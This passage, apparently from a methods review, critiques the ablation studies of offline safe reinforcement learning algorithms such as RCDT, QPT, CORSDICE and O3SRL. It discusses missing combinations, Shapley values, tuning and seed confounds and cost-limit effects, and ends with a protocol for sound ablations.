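| WCDT | W, C | 0.66 / 0.49 | 0.77 / 0.52 | 0.78 / 0.01 |
| QCDT | Q, C | 0.67 / 0.76 | 0.79 / 0.78 | 0.79 / 0.04 |
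| RCDT | W, Q, C | 0.68 / 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.45 | 0.80 / 0.01 |

The effect of removing one part from the full method is the difference between the last row and one of the three rows above it.

| Part removed | SwimmerVelocity | HopperVelocity | Walker2dVelocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | −0.01 / +0.30 | −0.01 / +0.33 | −0.01 / +0.03 |
| Q | −0.02 / +0.03 | −0.03 / +0.07 | −0.02 / 0.00 |
| C | 0.00 / +0.36 | 0.00 / +0.09 | 0.00 / +0.07 |

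Every variant has an average cost within the limit, so the variants can be compared by reward alone. Removing the cost penalty does not lower reward, and removing either of the other parts lowers it by at most 0.03. The ablation table gives no spread between training runs, so differences this small may be noise.

The cost differences could still matter at the strictest limit, which is 20. A policy with a raw cost of 20 at all three limits would have an average normalised cost of 0.58. WQDT on SwimmerVelocity and QCDT on both SwimmerVelocity and HopperVelocity are well above that average, so if their raw costs barely change with the target, they exceed the strictest limit. Scores for each limit would show whether W and C are needed at 20.

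The RCDT paper concludes that the method's three parts are complementary rather than redundant, because the full method performs best. But the HopperVelocity rewards suggest considerable redundancy. Removing all three parts lowers reward by 0.19, while removing any one lowers it by no more than 0.03, so any two parts provide most of the gain.

On the same task, each part lowers cost when it is added last, by 0.33 for W, 0.07 for Q and 0.09 for C. Yet adding all three to CDT raises cost from 0.22 to 0.45. If the parts acted independently, adding all three would lower cost by 0.49. At least some of the parts must therefore interact, unless the gap is noise or CDT differs from RCDT in other ways.

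### What five of eight combinations leave out

To find which parts interact, a researcher needs complete two-by-two grids. The interaction between W and Q when C is on, for instance, is:

(WQC − WC) − (QC − C)

The table has the first three scores, but nobody ran C alone. Estimating the interaction between W and Q when C is off requires scores for W alone and Q alone, which are also missing. The other pairs have the same problem, so the design cannot be used to estimate any pairwise interaction. It also doesn't show what one part adds to plain CDT, because every variant adds at least two.

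These gaps also rule out a Shapley value, a common way to divide a total gain among parts that interact. The Shapley value of a part is its average contribution over every order in which a researcher could add the parts. Consider an **invented** grid of rewards for two parts:

| | Without Q | With Q |
|---|---|---|
| Without W | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| With W | 0.70 | 0.80 |

If W is added first, it adds 0.20 and Q then adds 0.10. If Q is added first, it adds 0.25 and W then adds 0.05. The Shapley value is (0.20 + 0.05)/2 = 0.125 for W and (0.25 + 0.10)/2 = 0.175 for Q, which add up to the total gain of 0.30. Removing one part at a time gives only 0.05 for W and 0.10 for Q, which add up to half the total gain because the interaction is −0.15.

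With three parts there are six possible orders. A part comes first in two of them, last in two, and second after each of the other parts once. For W, this gives:

φ_W = ⅓(W − none) + ⅙(WQ − Q) + ⅙(WC − C) + ⅓(WQC − QC)

Only the last bracket is computable from RCDT's results. To see how much the missing scores matter, take the five real HopperVelocity rewards and fill the gaps with **invented** ones:

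| Invented rewards for one part alone | Shapley value of W | Q | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| W 0.77, Q 0.68, C 0.61 | 0.103 | 0.068 | 0.018 |
| W 0.65, Q 0.77, C 0.61 | 0.048 | 0.118 | 0.023 |

Both versions fit all the published scores, but W contributes the most in one and Q in the other. Running the three missing variants on three tasks with five seeds would take 45 training runs, which is modest for this benchmark because a single sequence model covers all three cost limits.

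### QPT's eight of sixteen combinations

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, test four parts of an algorithm called QPT. Like CDT, it is a transformer with reward and cost targets. It outputs a single action â, and training maximises:

w_r Q_r(s, â) − w_c Q_c(s, â) − ‖a − â‖²

The parts under test are CDT's data augmentation, the reward critic's term, the cost critic's term and an **inference ensemble**. At test time, the ensemble adds random noise to the reward target to create 50 candidate requests, all with the same cost target, and the transformer generates an action for each. QPT discards the actions whose estimated cost exceeds the remaining allowance and executes the one with the highest estimated reward.

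QPT's training target may make its cost critics too optimistic. QPT trains two critics for reward and two for cost, and uses the lower estimate of each pair in the target. This guards against overestimating reward, but it can also encourage underestimating cost.

Hu and colleagues ran the following combinations on harddense, a driving task with difficult roads and heavy traffic, and on HopperVelocity. They used three seeds and a cost limit of 10.

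| Row | Parts on | harddense | HopperVelocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.37 / 1.00 | 0.04 / 1.49 |
| 2 | augmentation | 0.40 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.65 |
| 3 | augmentation, reward critic | 0.48 / 0.94 | 0.85 / 0.99 |
| 4 | augmentation, cost critic | 0.43 / 0.14 | 0.15 / 0.22 |
| 5 | augmentation, both critics | 0.49 / 0.84 | 0.69 / 0.51 |
| 6 | augmentation, ensemble | 0.46 / 0.91 | 0.56 / 0.60 |
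| 7 | both critics, ensemble | 0.50 / 0.93 | 0.66 / 0.56 |
| 8 | all four | 0.50 / 0.81 | 0.88 / 0.45 |

The ensemble in rows 6 to 8 needs critics to choose among actions, so "critic" in this table refers only to the terms in the policy's training objective.

Eight pairs of rows differ in exactly one part.

| Part added | Already on | Rows | harddense | HopperVelocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | none | 1 → 2 | +0.03 / −0.06 | +0.50 / −0.84 |
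| Augmentation | all others | 7 → 8 | 0.00 / −0.12 | +0.22 / −0.11 |
| Reward critic | augmentation | 2 → 3 | +0.08 / 0.00 | +0.31 / +0.34 |
| Reward critic | augmentation, cost critic | 4 → 5 | +0.06 / +0.70 | +0.54 / +0.29 |
| Cost critic | augmentation | 2 → 4 | +0.03 / −0.80 | −0.39 / −0.43 |
| Cost critic | augmentation, reward critic | 3 → 5 | +0.01 / −0.10 | −0.16 / −0.48 |
| Ensemble | augmentation | 2 → 6 | +0.06 / −0.03 | +0.02 / −0.05 |
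| Ensemble | all others | 5 → 8 | +0.01 / −0.03 | +0.19 / −0.06 |

Hu and colleagues discuss six of these pairs. They leave out 3 → 5 and 4 → 5, which show how the two critics affect each other. Rows 2 to 5 cover every on/off combination of the two critics, with augmentation on and the ensemble off.

On harddense, the cost critic lowers cost by 0.80 without the reward critic but by only 0.10 with it, an interaction of +0.70. The interaction has a standard error of about 0.07, based on the published standard deviations, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the policy was already within the cost limit, so the 0.80 drop is worth little by itself.

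On HopperVelocity, the two critics interact in reward, not in cost as they do on the other task. The cost critic alone makes the policy so cautious that its reward falls from 0.54 to 0.15, and adding the reward critic raises it to 0.69. The interaction in reward is +0.23, with a standard error of about 0.04, while the interaction in cost is close to zero.

Row 3 also has a higher reward than row 5 on HopperVelocity, and both average costs are within the limit. A designer who isn't using the ensemble might therefore prefer to leave out the cost critic. But row 3's average cost is 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.04, so some of its training runs probably exceed the limit.

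The ensemble's contribution depends on the other parts too. On HopperVelocity, the ensemble adds 0.02 to reward without the critic terms and 0.19 with both. No row has the ensemble with only one critic term, so the data cannot show which term its contribution depends on. Hu and colleagues separately varied the number of candidates from 1 to 100, but only on harddense, where the ensemble makes little difference. Reward stayed between 0.48 and 0.52, a range comparable to the standard deviations.

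Eight of 16 combinations can be enough to estimate each part's own effect if the researcher balances them, as in the simulator study described earlier, where each part was on in half the runs. QPT's eight rows are unbalanced, with augmentation on in six and the ensemble on in only three. The table also has no row that removes a single critic term from the full method, so it can't show whether the finished algorithm needs both terms. The imitation term is on in every row, so the table doesn't test how behaviour regularisation interacts with the cost critic.

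Hu and colleagues picked these two tasks partly because QPT improved so much on other methods there, so the effects are likely to be larger than on a typical task. Their theorem doesn't make up for the missing evidence, because it assumes what the ablation has to test, that the critic terms make the policy more likely to choose high-reward and low-cost actions.

### Do the studies agree on Q-guidance?

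In both studies, adding a reward critic to a version with a cost penalty increases reward on HopperVelocity, but by very different amounts.

| Study | Before adding the reward critic | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCDT | 0.77 / 0.52 (W, C) | 0.80 / 0.45 (W, Q, C) | +0.03 / −0.07 |
| QPT | 0.15 / 0.22 (row 4) | 0.69 / 0.51 (row 5) | +0.54 / +0.29 |

The starting points probably explain much of this. RCDT's weighting already favours high-reward trajectories, so the policy has little to gain from a critic that also favours high reward. QPT has no such weighting, and its cost critic has nearly stopped the robot from earning reward. If W and Q substitute for each other, Q should add much more to RCDT's missing C-only variant than to WCDT.

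Cost also changed in opposite directions in the two studies, falling by 0.07 in RCDT and rising by 0.29 in QPT. RCDT gives no measure of spread, so its decrease is weak evidence that Q-guidance improves safety. QPT's increase is far larger than its standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.02. The scales also differ, since a normalised cost of 1 means a raw cost of 10 in QPT's experiments and between 20 and 80 in RCDT's.

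Both results are therefore compatible with a reward critic that helps when nothing else is pushing the policy towards reward, but they don't support a single figure for how much it helps. The effect also depends on the critic's weight, w_r. When Hu and colleagues increased w_r on HopperVelocity, reward rose up to w_r = 1 and dropped sharply at w_r = 2.

### Is the sequence model the most important part?

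The RCDT paper also describes the sequence-model backbone as a key reason for RCDT's performance. Its evidence is that CDT, which has none of the three additions, does better than BC-Safe on the same velocity tasks.

| Method | SwimmerVelocity | HopperVelocity | Walker2dVelocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 0.51 / 1.07 | 0.36 / 0.67 | 0.79 / 0.04 |
| CDT | 0.63 / 0.30 | 0.61 / 0.22 | 0.79 / 0.03 |

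The gap is large on two tasks and negligible on the third. The RCDT team trained CDT themselves, but their BC-Safe scores on SwimmerVelocity and Walker2dVelocity are identical to those Liu and colleagues published with DSRL in 2023. In the 2023 results, CDT scored 0.66 / 0.96 on SwimmerVelocity, so its cost was much closer to BC-Safe's than in the RCDT team's run. On Walker2dVelocity it scored 0.78 / 0.06, and BC-Safe was slightly better on both measures.

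RCDT's main results, which cover 34 tasks, show how unusual the velocity tasks are. CDT stays within the cost limit on all five velocity tasks, and BC-Safe does so on four. On the other 12 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, CDT stays within the limit on only four and BC-Safe on ten, so a backbone comparison on those 12 tasks would have favoured BC-Safe on safety.

The three additions may also matter more outside the velocity tasks. On the same 12 tasks, the full RCDT is within the limit on eight, compared with four for CDT. On the nine driving tasks, it raises average reward from 0.40 to 0.69. The ablation covers neither group, so it provides little evidence about the tasks where the additions seem to help most.

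Even on the velocity tasks, the combined effect of the three parts varies with the data. When the dataset was cut to the 80% of trajectories with the lowest reward, RCDT's lead over CDT on HopperVelocity shrank from 0.19 to 0.02. On SwimmerVelocity, with the lowest 60%, CDT's reward was 0.63 and RCDT's was 0.43, both within the limit.

The comparison with BC-Safe also changes several things at once. CDT uses a transformer instead of a simpler network, takes a history of states and actions as input, receives reward and cost targets, and trains on unsafe trajectories as well as safe ones. Any of these could account for its advantage. In the original CDT study, Liu and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison with a cloned policy that receives the current state and a cost target. This policy adapted reasonably well to targets within the range of the data. Beyond that range, its cost rose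 sharply on CarRun and its reward fell on other tasks, while CDT remained stable. This comparison doesn't separate the effects of the history, the reward target and the transformer. Training the same transformer on safe trajectories without any targets, and a simple network on all trajectories with both targets, would begin to do so.

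## Confounds these studies share

The descriptions of CDT and BC-Safe show how the two algorithms differ. Two variants of a single algorithm can also differ in ways that a results table doesn't list, such as how thoroughly the researchers tuned each one, which cost limit they chose and which training runs they happened to get. Any of these can be a confound, a difference other than the part under test that could explain the results.

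### Unequal tuning

Hyperparameters tuned for the full method may not suit its ablated variants. For example, a high learning rate may be harmless in the full method because a KL term keeps the policy close to the data. Removing the KL term without lowering the learning rate may then make training unstable, even if the variant would work at a lower rate. The BRAC study avoided this problem by tuning every variant separately.

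Unequal tuning can also decide which version counts as safe. Suppose the full method and the variant both have a true normalised cost of 1.1, measurements vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a measured cost of 1 or less counts as safe. A researcher who trains the variant with one setting has a 31% chance of getting a safe result. If the same researcher tries five settings for the full method and reports a safe result if there is one, the chance of reporting one is 84%.

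In *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025) took one precaution against this by giving their algorithm, CORSDICE, and all the baselines they trained the same computing budget for tuning. But for each algorithm they then reported the highest reward among the safe policies or, if none was safe, the result with the smallest violation. None of CORSDICE's 38 costs is above 1, and ten lie between 0.9 and 1. Selecting results this way could produce such a sharp cutoff. So could the algorithm, which is designed to use as much of the permitted cost as possible. New training runs with the chosen settings would help distinguish these explanations.

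Kim and colleagues tuned three settings of D-CORSDICE, the diffusion version of their method, but copied the scores of CDT, FISOR and another baseline from the FISOR paper. Part of any gap between D-CORSDICE and those baselines could therefore come from tuning.

In a fair ablation, researchers try the same number of hyperparameter settings for each version, drawn from ranges they fix in advance. They then retrain each version at its chosen setting with new seeds, so that a lucky measurement during tuning doesn't become the published result.

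### Tuning by running the policy

Equal tuning can still break the offline premise if researchers choose hyperparameters by running policies in the environment. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four settings that papers often treat as the same problem.

| Setting | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Train one policy offline | Keep it unchanged |
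| Pre-deployment selection | Train several policies offline, test them in the environment and pick one | Keep it unchanged |
| Post-deployment selection | Train several policies offline | Switch between them according to performance |
| Offline-to-online | Train one policy offline | Continue training on new experience |

Many papers describe their work as offline but in effect use pre-deployment selection, with no stated limit on the number of tests. These tests are harmless in a simulator, but on a real road they would cause the accidents that offline learning is supposed to prevent. Kim and colleagues mention training five settings with five seeds each. If each of those 25 policies runs for 20 episodes, choosing a setting takes 500 test episodes for one task at one cost limit.

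Jackson and colleagues propose counting those episodes. They train 20 policies per algorithm with randomly drawn settings and record many episodes from each. They then simulate a user who has eight of these policies and a budget of N test episodes. A bandit algorithm, which balances trying uncertain options against repeating good ones, decides which policy to run next, and each run gives one noisy score. After N episodes, the user deploys the policy that looks best, and the simulation records that policy's true average score. Repeating the simulation 500 times gives a curve of performance against tuning budget.

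On nine datasets without costs, no algorithm was consistently best. ReBRAC led at one or more budgets on five datasets, and IQL did on four. On some datasets, performance temporarily fell as the budget grew. Jackson and colleagues traced one dip, for ReBRAC on hopper-medium, to "distractor policies", which have a mediocre average score but an unusually high score in their best episode. A user who has seen only one episode per policy may pick a distractor because of one lucky score.

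The equivalent danger under a cost limit is a policy with rare but severe violations. Suppose the limit is 10, and a policy has a cost of 0 in 90% of episodes and 200 in the rest. Its average cost is 20, twice the limit, but it has a 59% chance of incurring no cost in its first five test episodes and a 39% chance of averaging within the limit over 20 episodes.

A tuning budget for offline safe learning should count the safety cost incurred during testing as well as the number of episodes. If two variants reach the same final score, the one that needed fewer dangerous tests is the better offline method.

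### Estimating cost without running the policy

Off-policy evaluation uses data collected by one policy to estimate how another would perform. If it estimated cost accurately, researchers could choose settings without running the policies in the environment.

The simplest method averages the cost critic's estimates over the starting states, so it inherits the critic's errors. Importance sampling instead weights each recorded episode by the product of the ratios π(a|s)/π_β(a|s) over its steps. Over 1,000 steps, a ratio of 1.01 at each step gives a weight of about 21,000, while a ratio of 0.99 gives about 0.00004, so a few episodes dominate the estimate.

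COptiDICE and related methods use one weight for each recorded state and action:

estimated cost = E[w(s, a) c(s, a)], averaged over the dataset

Here w(s, a) is how often the new policy would be in state s and take action a, divided by how often this happens in the data. Newer versions of this approach train more stably and earn more reward, but Kim and colleagues found that they no longer estimate cost correctly. These versions ignore part of the gradient during training, so their weights correct for which action the policy chooses in each state but not for how often it reaches that state.

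Suppose half the recorded drivers turn right at a fork, and everyone on the right-hand road then incurs a cost of 1. A new policy turns right 90% of the time but otherwise drives as the recorded drivers did. On the right-hand road its actions match the data, so every action weight there is 1 and the estimated cost is 0.5, while the true cost is 0.9. A correct estimate must multiply the weight of the right-hand road by 1.8, because the new policy reaches it 1.8 times as often.

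CORSDICE computes this missing weight, w(s), from a balance condition:

w(s) d(s) = (1 − γ) p₀(s) + γ × (weighted arrivals from other states and actions)

In this equation, d(s) is how often state s appears in the data, and p₀(s) is the chance that an episode starts there. Multiplying w(s) by the action weight gives w(s, a), which CORSDICE uses to estimate cost and adjust the Lagrange multiplier.

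Kim and colleagues tested the correction on three tasks without costs by comparing estimated and actual discounted rewards. The table lists the root mean squared error, with two earlier estimators for comparison.

| Estimator | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action weights only | 90.6 | 87.6 | 111.6 |
| Action and state weights | 20.7 | 26.4 | 9.2 |
| DualDICE | 58.1 | 162.8 | 20.5 |
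| IHOPE | 78.6 | 57.9 | 90.0 |

Adding the state weights cuts the error by 70% to 92%. Kim and colleagues also write that the version without the weights completely fails to meet cost limits, but they support this claim with errors in reward. Training both versions on DSRL would show how much the state weights matter for safety.

Cost is usually harder to estimate than reward. If violations are rare, only a few transitions contain information about them, and reweighting the data cannot make up for a kind of crash that is absent from it. The estimates also use discounted cost, and CORSDICE and DSRL convert the limit to that scale by assuming that cost is the same at every step. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, a limit of 10 becomes a discounted limit of about 1. A policy that incurs a cost of 100 around step 500 has a discounted cost of only 0.66, so it meets the discounted limit despite incurring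 ten times the permitted cost.

Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, try to avoid off-policy evaluation. Their framework, O3SRL, uses a bandit algorithm to choose λ from a short list. It trains an ordinary offline learner for ten updates on this reward:

r − λ (c − (1 − γ)κ)

O3SRL makes the chosen λ less likely to be chosen again if the policy scored well with it. This requires estimating the current policy's score at only one λ, rather than over a continuous range. But the convergence proof assumes that the offline learner's estimate of that score is unbiased, and estimates from offline critics are often biased. O3SRL therefore relies less on off-policy estimates but still needs them.

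### The choice of cost limit

Suppose removing a part raises an algorithm's raw cost from 8 to 15. With a limit of 10, the removal makes a safe policy unsafe. With a limit of 20 both versions are safe, and with a limit of 5 neither is. Raw cost rises by the same amount in all three cases, but a table that reports only whether each policy is safe would support a different conclusion in each.

The limit can also change the score of an unchanged policy, as it did for plain behaviour cloning on CarGoal1. On CarButton1, the clone's normalised cost is 1.38 in the results of Liu and colleagues and 6.19 in those of Keswani and colleagues. The 1.38 is an average over limits of 20, 40 and 80, which multiplies raw cost by:

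(1/20 + 1/40 + 1/80) / 3 = 0.0292

Keswani and colleagues divide raw cost by a limit of 10, which alone makes their score about 3.4 times as high as it would be under the DSRL limits. On their scale, 1.38 becomes 4.73. Kim and colleagues retrained the clone under the DSRL limits and measured 1.73, or 5.93 on the same scale. The difference between these two sets of training runs is as large as most of the remaining gap. The factor is the same for the other two simulators because all of these limits are half as large there.

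This conversion works only for an algorithm that does not use the limit. Other algorithms learn a different policy for each limit, as the results for O3SRL show. Each cell lists the normalised reward, then the raw cost calculated from the published normalised cost.

| Task | Limit 5 | Limit 20 | Limit 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.25 / 0.0 | 0.26 / 1.2 | 0.53 / 28.4 |
| DroneRun | 0.32 / 3.4 | 0.38 / 8.2 | 0.38 / 17.6 |
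| BallCircle | 0.62 / 0.3 | 0.69 / 11.6 | 0.76 / 25.6 |
| DroneCircle | 0.49 / 1.2 | 0.53 / 7.2 | 0.65 / 34.0 |

On BallRun, raising the cost limit from 5 to 20 barely changes the policy, while raising it to 40 doubles the reward. An ablation run at a limit of 20 could therefore miss a component that matters at 40. On DroneRun, raising the limit from 20 to 40 increases the cost but not the reward.

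Kim and colleagues ran a similar test on CORSDICE and several baselines. CORSDICE's cost fell as the limit became stricter, whereas the baselines responded inconsistently and their costs sometimes rose. For an algorithm that responds inconsistently, an ablation at one limit may measure little more than chance. Because these tests involve only complete methods, they don't show which part makes an algorithm respond to the limit. An ablation would show this if it ran the full method and the variant at every limit and reported the raw cost at each.

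### Too few training runs

Training an algorithm twice with different random seeds can produce one safe policy and one unsafe policy. Keswani and colleagues list FOCAL's normalised cost on CarGoal2 as 0.65, with a standard deviation of 1.10 over three runs, and label the policy safe. A rough 95% interval for the long-run average is:

0.65 ± 4.30 × 1.10/√3 = 0.65 ± 2.73

The factor of 4.30 comes from the t distribution and allows for how imprecise an estimate of spread from three runs is. The upper end of the interval is 3.38, more than three times the limit. The lower end is negative, which is impossible for a cost, so the formula is only an approximation.

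FOCAL's three individual runs can be estimated fairly closely from their mean and standard deviation. The standard deviation of three non-negative numbers is largest when two of them are zero, and it is then √3 (about 1.73) times their mean. FOCAL's standard deviation is 1.69 times its mean, so two runs must have had almost no cost and the third a cost of about 1.9 times the limit. Results in Chemingui and colleagues' comparison follow the same pattern.

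| Algorithm and task | Normalised cost | Implied runs | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOCAL, CarGoal2 | 0.65 ± 1.10 | about 0, 0 and 1.9 | safe |
| O3SRL, DroneRun | 0.68 ± 1.18 | about 0, 0 and 2.0 | safe |
| CPQ, BallCircle | 1.11 ± 1.92 | about 0, 0 and 3.3 | unsafe |

Each of the three algorithms broke the limit in one of its three runs. Their labels differ because they depend on how badly that run failed. Someone who deploys a single policy also needs to know the probability that a training run meets the limit. With two safe runs out of three, the 95% confidence interval for that probability is 9% to 99%. At the same confidence level, three safe runs out of three show only that the probability is above 37%, ten out of ten that it is above 74%, and 59 out of 59 that it is above 95%.

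More evaluation episodes cannot replace more training runs. Sixty episodes from three policies measure those three policies well, but they provide only three examples of what training can produce.

Pairing the runs makes an ablation more precise. The researcher trains both versions with the same seeds, tests them from the same starting positions and analyses the difference for each seed. These costs are **invented**:

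| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.78 |
| Variant | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Difference | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

A comparison that ignores the pairs gives a 95% interval of −0.24 to 0.64 for the difference, so the part might have no effect. The paired interval is 0.11 to 0.29. Pairing helps only if a seed that is bad for one version tends to be bad for the other. This is likely when both versions share trained critics or differ only at test time, and less likely when the change alters the network and therefore its random starting weights.

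In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues made the general case for interval estimates. On a set of Atari games, they found that conclusions based on average scores alone often differed from those supported by a fuller statistical analysis. They recommended bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the runs, and the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of scores. The interquartile mean suits reward but is a poor choice for cost, because it discards the runs with the worst violations. The performance profile, which they also recommended, adapts better to cost. It would plot the share of runs at or below each cost value, and its height at a normalised cost of 1 would be the share that met the limit.

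Evaluation practice in offline safe learning has changed little since then. Keswani and colleagues and Chemingui and colleagues both use three runs per task and report standard deviations. Kim and colleagues use five but give no measure of spread in their main results. Jackson and colleagues, who work without safety constraints, report 95% intervals based on 20 trained policies per algorithm.

### Different code and base algorithms

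Two papers can use the same dataset, cost limit and algorithm but reach different conclusions about whether the policy is safe. Both sets of results below use a cost limit of 5. Each cell lists normalised reward, then normalised cost.

| Algorithm and task | Keswani and colleagues | Chemingui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CPQ, CarRun | 1.06 / 10.49 | 0.93 / 0.20 |
| CPQ, BallRun | 0.85 / 13.67 | 0.09 / 2.20 |
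| FISOR, BallRun | 0.18 / 0.00 | 0.09 / 1.28 |
| FISOR, DroneRun | 0.30 / 0.55 | 0.31 / 2.52 |

The safety label flips in three of the four rows. CPQ's cost on CarRun differs by a factor of about 50, far more than the effect of most parts in this field's ablations. Differences in code, settings or training length could all contribute. If a researcher took the full method's score from one paper and the variant's from another, the gap could come entirely from such differences. (Code can also contain errors that affect only one version, as in the DeFlow comparison of fixed and adaptive weights.)

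Jackson and colleagues found that even in popular libraries, an algorithm's code differs substantially from that of the algorithm it builds on, and many of the differences are unrelated to the new idea. Their program, Unifloral, combines the parts of many offline algorithms and lets a researcher switch each part on or off in a settings file. The rest of the code stays the same, so an ablation changes only what the researcher intends.

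TD3-AWR, built with Unifloral, replaces ReBRAC's penalty on departing from the data with AWR and keeps the term that follows the critic's gradient. It beat ReBRAC at every tuning budget on six of nine datasets and lost at every budget on one. AWR and gradient-based extraction can therefore work together, which a test that replaces one with the other can't show. Unifloral has no cost critic or Lagrange multiplier, so the combination's safety under a cost limit remains untested.

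The base algorithm can also determine whether a component appears useful. MOPO learns a simulator from the data and trains a policy inside it. When Jackson and colleagues kept that simulator but trained the policy with ReBRAC, the combination outperformed earlier model-based methods on six of nine datasets. Someone comparing only complete algorithms could have mistaken weaknesses in the policy training for weaknesses in the simulator.

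Chemingui and colleagues ran the corresponding test under a cost limit. They replaced TD3+BC, O3SRL's usual offline learner, with IQL and kept O3SRL's method of choosing λ.

| Offline learner | BallCircle | CarCircle | DroneCircle | AntCircle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 0.62 / 0.06 | 0.66 / 0.11 | 0.49 / 0.23 | 0.48 / 0.00 |
| IQL | 0.54 / 0.06 | 0.63 / 0.10 | 0.42 / 0.03 | 0.41 / 0.06 |

O3SRL stays well within the cost limit on all four tasks with either TD3+BC or IQL, though it earns 0.03 to 0.08 less reward on each task with IQL. It doesn't depend on TD3+BC to meet the limit on these tasks. But every row of the table uses O3SRL's method of choosing λ, so the table doesn't show how much that method contributes with either learner. To find out whether its effect carries over, a researcher would train both learners with O3SRL's changing λ and with a well-tuned fixed λ. If switching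 from the fixed λ to the changing one affects reward and cost similarly for both learners, there is some reason to expect the same effect with a third.

### Network size, training length and checkpoints

Removing a part often makes the network smaller and replacing one often makes it larger, so the variant may perform differently because its capacity has changed. Jackson and colleagues note that offline algorithms commonly differ in the number of layers, their width and the use of normalisation.

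Kim and colleagues' results show how much the choice of network can matter. They trained behavior-cloning policies on the DSRL datasets, once with a small network that outputs a Gaussian distribution over actions and once with a larger diffusion model. With both scores converted to a cost limit of 10, the small network's cost on CarButton1 is 5.9 and the diffusion model's is 14.5. On CarGoal2 the costs are almost equal, at 3.6 and 3.7. The models differ in both type and size, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences on the CarButton1 gap. A fairer ablation would match the number of parameters, or keep the removed part's layers in place and disable only its function.

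Training length is another hidden difference. Kim and colleagues trained for a million updates, ten times as many as DSRL, so that the baselines would converge. BC-Safe's average on the driving tasks went from 0.18 / 0.58 in DSRL to 0.45 / 0.18. Its cost on hardsparse, the one task where filtering out unsafe trajectories had appeared to raise cost, fell from 3.25 to 0.19. The earlier figure therefore looks like a result of short training or an error, although Kim and colleagues' tuning may also have helped. If a variant learns more slowly than the full method, stopping both after the same short period can make a useful variant look ineffective.

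Researchers also must choose which checkpoint, or saved copy of the policy, to evaluate. Suppose the cost limit is 1 and two versions both have an average cost of 1.2 late in training. Their costs are normally distributed across checkpoints, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3. If a researcher measures ten independent checkpoints of each and reports the lowest cost, the steadier version looks safe 21% of the time and the erratic one 95% of the time. Reporting the lowest cost therefore favors versions whose cost varies more, and it requires online tests that an offline user can't run.

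Always evaluating the last checkpoint avoids both problems. Chemingui and colleagues do this, although their theorem covers an average over the policies from every round of training. Evaluating the averaged policy on a few tasks would show whether the difference matters.

### Selective choice of tasks

An ablation on two tasks may be weak evidence about the other 36 in DSRL, especially if the researchers chose the two after seeing the results. Suppose a component has no effect on any task, but the measured differences from adding it have a standard deviation of 0.2. The largest of 38 such differences will be about 0.43 on average, which could be mistaken for a substantial improvement.

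The choice of test tasks can mislead even without cherry-picking. Jackson and colleagues found that most of the offline algorithms they studied had originally been tested only on running tasks and tasks with a robotic hand. They retested three model-based methods whose designers had tested them only on running tasks. On every dataset from other tasks, these methods ranked sixth or lower out of ten algorithms and failed to beat behaviour cloning.

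The O3SRL study swaps offline learners only on the four circling tasks, where O3SRL's cost with TD3+BC is at most 0.23. DroneRun, where one training run had about twice the permitted cost, would have been a harder test. A sound selection includes tasks of each type and at least one on which the full method's cost is close to the limit, because a component that lowers cost can have little effect on a task that is already safe.

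### A protocol for a sound ablation

The following protocol tests whether one part of an offline safe RL algorithm matters. Researchers can use it when they remove or replace a part, and can extend it to a grid of several parts if they train every combination.

1. **Write down the question first.** Name the part, the expected effect on reward and cost, and the smallest effect that would matter. Choose the tasks before training, say two from each simulator, including some on which the full method has trouble meeting the limit.
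2. **Use one program for both versions.** Control the part with a setting, and keep the data, training length and other components fixed. If the change alters the size of the network, add a version with matched size.
3. **Tune both versions equally.** Draw the same number of settings for each from fixed ranges. Report how many test episodes the choice required and how much cost they incurred, or choose by an offline rule and report how well it predicted actual cost.
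4. **Test at three cost limits.** Set at least one below the average cost of the dataset, so that plain imitation would fail. Report raw cost for each limit separately.
5. **Retrain with new, paired seeds.** Use at least ten per version and evaluate the last checkpoint. If the differences in cost between pairs have a standard deviation of 0.3, ten pairs give a 95% interval of about ±0.21.
6. **Report more than averages.** For each task and limit, give the paired differences in reward and cost with intervals, and the number of runs that met the limit. Record λ and the policy's distance from the data, since either can change to compensate for the missing part.
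7. **Repeat the comparison where it might fail.** Swap the offline learner, or use a dataset with a different mix of safe and unsafe behaviour, and calculate the interaction with the part under test.

The main comparison, steps 4 and 5, needs 360 training runs to cover two versions, six tasks, three limits and ten seeds. Tuning with ten settings for each version, task and limit adds another 360. Kim and colleagues report about 200 seconds per run for CORSDICE on a single consumer graphics card when many runs train together. At that speed, all 720 runs would take about 40 hours. Diffusion models and transformers take longer to train, so researchers who use them may have to test fewer tasks. Cutting seeds instead would make it harder to tell how often training produces an unsafe policy.
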